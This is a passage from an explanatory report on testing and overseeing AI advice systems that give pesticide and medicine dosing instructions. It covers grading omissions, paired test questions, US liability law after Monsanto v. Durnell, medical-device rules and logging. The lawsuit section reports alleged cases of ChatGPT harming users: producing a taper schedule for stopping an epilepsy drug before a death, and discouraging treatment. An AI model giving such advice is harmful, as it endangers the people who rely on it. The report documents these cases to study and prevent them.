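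Chatbots can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Copilot 76 questions in Thai and repeated 19 of them after 1, 7 and 14 days. The answers stayed essentially the same, including the incorrect ones. All three chatbots also failed to mention contraception for medicines that require it, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the omission.

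### Who or what should grade the answers

Running 600 questions five times each produces 3,000 answers, too many for most teams to grade by hand. Teams usually have another language model grade them, but language models are poor at detecting omissions, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found the same weakness in grading answers to patients. AI judges ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one 49 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the model and instructions, while guessing would give 50 percent. The best judge used GPT-5 Mini. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 percent of all the answers. Even when the judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6 percent of the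 time.

The choice of judge also changes the score. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark of farming conversations, three models graded the same answers about pests for completeness from 0 to 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the tested models, received 2.89, 2.63 and 2.35. With a pass mark of 2.5, it would have passed with two judges and failed with the third. The judges mostly ranked the tested models in the same order, so they are more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

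Human reviewers also disagree. In the pregnancy study, agreement on safety between the two groups of reviewers was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two doctors reviewed possible omissions for Lin and colleagues. At least one doctor confirmed 141 omissions, but both confirmed only 71 of those.

Written criteria help graders agree on how serious a missing fact is. When Fox and colleagues had pairs of models grade this, agreement was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them, although the pairs of models and some of the facts also differed. Human answers are not a safe substitute for criteria. The researchers checked 98 reference notes written by clinicians against the consultations and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note.

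A condition record avoids much of this because people decide before the test what each answer must include. The grader can then compare each answer with the record field by field, as a verifier does. The grader should not share code with the system's own verifier, or both could make the same mistake.

Before relying on the grader, evaluators should have two people score about 200 answers and check how many of the omissions the grader finds. Real omissions may be rare, so evaluators should plant some in these answers. Planting them takes care, as only 71 of 126 attempts by Fox and colleagues to remove a fact completely from a note passed inspection. The others failed mainly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

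### A test with paired questions

A system can do well on separate questions without using the conditions. If half the questions describe permitted sprays, a system that always gives the full rate will get half of them right. Paired questions prevent this because the questions in each pair differ in only one fact, and the system passes only if it answers both correctly.

These pairs use the tomato record, which allows at most three sprays of 1.5 pints per acre and 4 pints a year:

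| Fact changed | First question | Second question | How the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Tomatoes | Peppers | From a rate to a refusal, because peppers are not on the label |
| Time since the last spray | 8 days | 5 days | From "spray today" to "wait two more days" |
| Amount already used this year | 1.5 pints per acre | 3 pints per acre | The maximum falls from 1.5 pints to 1 pint per acre |
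| Planned harvest | In 6 days | In 4 days | From permission to a warning that the harvest is too early |
| Water nearby | A stream beside the field | No water | The 25-foot strip becomes unnecessary |
| Variety | Cherry tomatoes | Plum tomatoes | No change |

The last pair identifies systems that react to irrelevant details. A system that refuses every question also fails most of the pairs, because at least one question in each should be answered.

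Evaluators can also keep the question the same and change the label, for example by raising the wait before harvest from five days to six in a test copy. If the system still answers "five", it is using the model's memory or an old record. A similar test for medicines should include warnings that general articles rarely mention. Rayeed and colleagues found that the label for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine warned of a type of glaucoma, but neither Wikipedia nor the research abstracts they checked mentioned this risk.

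A full test could have these steps:

1. Choose 50 products, including some with recently changed labels and some with limits in a separate document.
2. Write six pairs for each product, or 600 questions, partly in the everyday language of real users.
3. Set the pass marks, such as 95 percent of pairs correct and no critical omissions.
4. Run every question five times through the complete system, including any step that shortens or translates the answer.
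5. Grade the answers against the condition records, and have people check every failure and a sample of the passes.

Testing the complete system matters because the software around a good model can still drop a condition. IFPRI's *Beyond the model* similarly recommends evaluating the model, the system and the process around it when assessing agricultural AI.

Even if the system gives all 3,000 answers without a critical omission, its failure rate could still be above 0.1 percent, because the runs and many of the questions are related. An error in one product's record could spoil all 60 answers about that product. If evaluators count products instead, finding no failures in 50 products is still consistent with a problem in up to about 6 percent of products.

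The developers should keep the questions private, so that nobody tunes the system to them, and reuse them after each update. Suppose 12 pairs that used to pass now fail, and 2 that used to fail now pass. The overall score has dropped by only 3 percentage points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. If most of the 12 pairs concern the time since the last spray, the developers know which condition to investigate.

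## Who is responsible, and how to detect failures after release

Tests can't find every failure before release, so some users will get an instruction without its label conditions. If a user violates an omitted condition and harm results, US law can hold several people responsible, although few of its rules were written with software in mind.

| Who | Pesticides | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| User | Commits an offence by breaking a label condition | Commits no labeling offence |
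| Manufacturer | Must use the approved label and report harmful effects | Must supply adequate directions and warnings |
| Seller | May not make claims that differ substantially from the registration | Answers for its own mistakes, such as a wrong pharmacy label |
| Licensed adviser | Can face a lawsuit for a negligent recommendation | Doctors and pharmacists can face malpractice suits |
| Company offering the advice system | No specific rule unless it also sells pesticides, but state negligence law may apply | State law, plus device rules for some software |

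### What pesticide law says about advice

If an advice system tells the tomato grower how much to spray but leaves out the five-day wait before harvest, and she picks after two days, she has broken the law and the system's mistake is no defence. The U.S. Code exempts some people from penalties, such as sellers who hold a signed guaranty from their supplier and carriers, but it does not exempt users who relied on bad advice.

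Companies have a separate duty not to sell a registered pesticide with claims that differ substantially from those in its registration. EPA's *Statements of Enforcement Policies and Interpretations*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), extends this to advertisements in any medium open to pesticide users or the public. No one who sells or distributes pesticides may place or sponsor an advertisement that recommends a registered product for an unregistered use. EPA allows advertisements for most of the label departures that section 2(ee) permits. A garden centre could therefore advertise the invented tomato insecticide against a caterpillar the label doesn't list, but not for use on peppers.

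The policy dates from 1989 and doesn't mention software. If the garden centre's own chatbot recommends the product for peppers and shows a "buy" button, the answer looks much like an advertisement. The same answer from a general chatbot whose owner sells no pesticides falls outside the rule. The Code's list of unlawful acts doesn't include advice from someone who neither sells nor uses the product.

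State law fills part of this gap. California regulates what licensed advisers must put in a recommendation, and an injured person in any state can try to sue an adviser or a software company for negligence. The grower would have to show that the company owed her reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused her loss. Causation can be hard to prove, because the company can argue that she would have picked early even if the answer had included the waiting period before harvest.

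It may also be unclear which company to sue, because one firm may supply the label data, another the language model and a third the app. According to Precision Farming Dealer's *Are You Liable if Your Big Data Platform Is Negligent*, some farm software contracts disclaim liability for damage from using the software, and others make the farmer defend the provider in court if someone sues over the provider's recommendation. Such a contract can't bind a neighbour who never signed it, so the neighbour could still sue over pesticide drift.

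### Monsanto v. Durnell

The most important recent case on pesticide labels was against a manufacturer, Monsanto. John Durnell used its weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri in 2019, claiming Monsanto had failed to warn him that Roundup could cause cancer, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient at the time, was not likely to cause cancer, and had never required a cancer warning.

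On June 25, 2026, the Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. FIFRA forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) applies that clause in three steps:

1. A state's duty to warn counts as a labeling requirement, even when a jury enforces it through damages. Both sides agreed on this.
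2. EPA must find that a label has all necessary warnings before it registers a product. The manufacturer must then use that label until EPA approves or requires a change, so the approved label is itself a federal requirement.
3. Durnell's claim would have required a cancer warning that the approved label did not have, so FIFRA bars it.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, disagreed with the second step. In her view, the federal requirement is FIFRA's ban on selling misbranded pesticides, including those without a necessary warning. Missouri's duty to warn requires the same thing, so it adds no new requirement. She relied on a provision that registration is no defence to an offence under FIFRA, which means that EPA can approve a label that still breaks the law.

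Her best example involved another Roundup product. EPA approved its label in 1999, then found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and penalised Monsanto for misbranding. This is hard to reconcile with the government's statement to the Court that EPA doesn't bring such cases against companies using an approved label. But the majority also held that the provision on registration applies only to federal offences, not to state lawsuits. The example therefore weakens the majority's account of EPA's practice more than it weakens the majority's legal conclusion.

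Justice Thomas joined the majority but, in a separate opinion, doubted that Congress may regulate how people use a pesticide in their own backyards. No other justice joined that opinion, and the user offence remains in force.

### Whether the ruling moved liability to advisers

Some companies have used the decision to sell software. TELUS's *Monsanto v. Durnell ruling* (2026), a marketing article for a label database, tells farm advisers that the decision "shifts risk onto advisors" but later says, in a table, "Your professional liability remains the same."

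An adviser who recommends the wrong rate can still be sued, as was true before the Supreme Court's decision in Durnell's case. Durnell wanted different words on a label, whereas someone suing an adviser over a wrong rate argues that the adviser should have followed the existing label. The Court also noted that states remain free to regulate the sale and use of pesticides, which leaves room for rules like California's.

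People who can no longer sue a manufacturer over a missing warning may sue someone else instead, so advisers might face more claims even though their duties are the same. But manufacturers can still be sued on other grounds. National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026) lists defective design, negligent testing, fraud and breach of warranty among the claims that may survive. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims Challenging EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels* (2026) adds claims about advertising and about risks that EPA did not consider.

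The head of the Agricultural Retailers Association reached nearly the opposite conclusion from TELUS. In CropLife's *'Pesticide Safety Decisions Must Remain Grounded in Science'*, he said the decision "protects the entire agricultural supply chain". That also goes too far, since the Court did not decide any claim against a retailer or applicator. Michael Herz, a law professor, is more careful in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). He argues that the case depended on one provision of one statute and that nobody should draw larger conclusions from it.

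The decision probably gives little help to a company whose advice system drops a condition. A grower who sues because the answer left out the five-day wait is asking only for what the approved label already says. The Court had no reason to consider the harder case of a user who sues because the system repeated the label faithfully but didn't mention a risk that EPA had rejected.

The majority mentioned that other federal laws, including the one on nonprescription medicines, have similar clauses. But the nonprescription medicine law expressly preserves state product liability suits, so the majority's reasoning may not apply to those medicines.

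### When dosing software is a medical device

No agency reviews pesticide advice software before release, but some medicine software needs such a review because the law treats it as a medical device.

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its developer intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software in 2016, but only if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. An app that calculates a particular child's painkiller dose for a parent doesn't qualify for this exemption, because the parent isn't a health professional. The FDA can still choose not to enforce the device rules for low-risk functions.

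In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption to be more lenient towards software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The exemption still doesn't cover software for patients, because only Congress can extend it.

Under Regulation 2017/745 in the European Union, whether software is a medical device also depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives it. A program that only stores leaflets or finds passages in them is generally not a device. A program that provides information for decisions about an individual's treatment usually is, and it belongs at least in class IIa, which requires an assessment by an independent body. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause death or serious harm.

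Under these rules, a system that asks for a child's weight and states the exact dose is more likely to count as a device than one that displays the whole dosing table, but it is also less likely to lose a condition. Developers should get legal advice before they build the feature, rather than drop the weight question to avoid regulation.

General chatbots are harder to classify because people use them for many purposes. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Such a statement helps a company argue that its product isn't a medical device, but regulators can also consider how the company advertises it.

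### Lawsuits over AI advice

The case most relevant to label conditions concerns lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug. On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She died in February (Hill, 2026, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*). The complaint states that she went from 400 milligrams a day to zero. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, 2026, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*).

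Lamotrigine's US label recommends that patients stopping the drug reduce the dose in steps over at least two weeks. A schedule could meet that limit and still be dangerous for a patient whose doctor has not agreed that she should stop. For a drug like this, the doctor's decision is a required condition, and an advice system should refer the patient to the doctor instead of producing a schedule.

Two other suits from 2026 accuse OpenAI of giving unlicensed medical advice, but neither seems to be mainly about a dose. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a blood clot in his lungs. The other plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT's advice on treating his mental health problems broke California law, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

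As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over an AI system's pesticide advice, even after the loss of the sesame crop in Chuzhou. No regulator appears to have taken public enforcement action over an AI's dosing or pesticide instructions either.

### Logging and sampling answers

Lawsuits come too late to prevent harm and reveal only a few failures. A company can find more of them itself if it does the following:

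1. Log the source of every instruction.
2. Check regularly for new labels.
3. When a label changes or a record turns out to be wrong, find the past answers that used it and correct those that still matter.
4. Check samples of real conversations for critical omissions.
5. Let users report harm, and pass the reports on.

For each answer, the log needs to include the final text the user saw, the time, the product's registration number, the versions of the label and condition record, the facts the user gave, and the model version. If the company saves only the conversation, it can see that it told someone to wait five days but not which label that instruction came from.

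The company should keep the log for as long as the answer can matter. Where the Reflex label allows use only every other year, for example, an answer can still matter two seasons later. Medicine logs contain health information, so the company should store only the facts the answer depended on and restrict who can read them.

A log can also become evidence against the company, which gives the company a reason to record less. But if it keeps no log, it can't show that a disputed answer was complete. Without such a record, nobody could determine what ChatGPT had told the man with bromide poisoning.

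Random samples give good estimates of how common omissions are but often miss rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 lacks a critical condition, a monthly sample of 200 answers has an 82 percent chance of containing no such answer.

Software should therefore check every answer that contains an amount, and people should read two samples, one random and one drawn mainly from conversations where conditions are more likely to be left out. These include long conversations, follow-up questions about totals, and answers about products whose labels have just changed. The company should calculate its omission rate only from the random sample, because the other is chosen to contain more failures.

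### A label change and the answers before it

Take the invented tomato insecticide with a five-day wait before harvest. On June 1, EPA accepts a new label that raises the wait to seven days. The developers check for new labels every Monday, find this one on June 7, and correct the record the same day. By then the system has given 2,400 answers based on the old record. The log lets software sort them:

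| User's situation on June 7 | Answers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has sprayed and plans to pick less than seven days after spraying | 60 | Send a message today with the new date |
| May still spray this year | 840 | Send the new waiting time this week |
| Has finished spraying and picking | 1,500 | Send nothing |

One grower in the first group sprayed on June 6. The system told her not to pick before June 11, and the new date is June 13. Her message could read:

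> The newest label for this product requires seven days between spraying and picking. You sprayed on June 6, so the earliest you can pick is June 13. The label on your container may still show five days.

The last sentence matters because the label on her own container is the binding one. If it still says five days, she could lawfully pick on June 11. The system can recommend the longer wait anyway, since waiting longer doesn't violate any condition on the label.

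Suppose 300 of the 900 people who need a message used the system without an account. The company can't contact them directly, so it should post a notice and show them the correction if they return on the same device. Asking for a phone number before giving a rate would let the company reach more people, though some would leave rather than give their number.

Other changes need a different response. If the new label shortens the wait, the old answers are just stricter than necessary, and an urgent message would waste people's attention. If the new label removes tomatoes, everyone who may still spray them needs to hear about it. People with old containers may still be allowed to use them, so the message has to explain how to check.

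An error in the record is worse than a label change. If the wait was always seven days and someone entered five, all 2,400 answers were wrong from the start. People in the last group then need a message too, because they may have picked too early and some may still have tomatoes in storage or on sale.

### Reporting harm

Every answer with an instruction should include a visible way to report a problem. If the user describes symptoms, the system should first give them the emergency number and the local poison centre's number. In the United States, poison centres answer at 1-800-222-1222 day and night. The National Pesticide Information Center's *Regulation of Pesticide Labels* page gives 1-800-858-7378 for questions about pesticides, but that line is open only from 8 a.m. to noon Pacific time on weekdays, so it can't replace a poison centre in an emergency.

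Once the person is safe, a short form can collect the product and registration number, what they did, what happened, and whether they had also read the label. The software can attach the AI's answer and its log entry, so the user doesn't have to find them.

The company should then pass the report on. FDA accepts reports about medicines from consumers and professionals through its MedWatch programme. For pesticides, a report to the manufacturer is especially useful because FIFRA requires manufacturers to give EPA new factual information about unreasonable adverse effects, and sets civil and criminal penalties if they don't. A company that only gives advice doesn't have this duty. If the problem is in the label itself, anyone can petition EPA to modify the product's registration.

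Official data alone would probably not reveal a pattern of AI mistakes. The misuse studies classify what people did, not where they got their instructions. Someone who followed a chatbot's instruction to return to a treated area after one hour would be recorded only as having returned too early. Investigators chose most of these categories before chatbots were common, and poison centre staff have to deal with the exposure first.

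Until reporting forms routinely include a question about AI, anyone who reports a case involving AI instructions should record the name of the system, the date and the exact instruction in the written description. Poison centres and regulators could add one question, "Where did you get the instructions?", with answers that include the label, a doctor or pharmacist, a shop, a website and an AI system. This would also show how often people go wrong after reading the label, providing a baseline for the AI figures.
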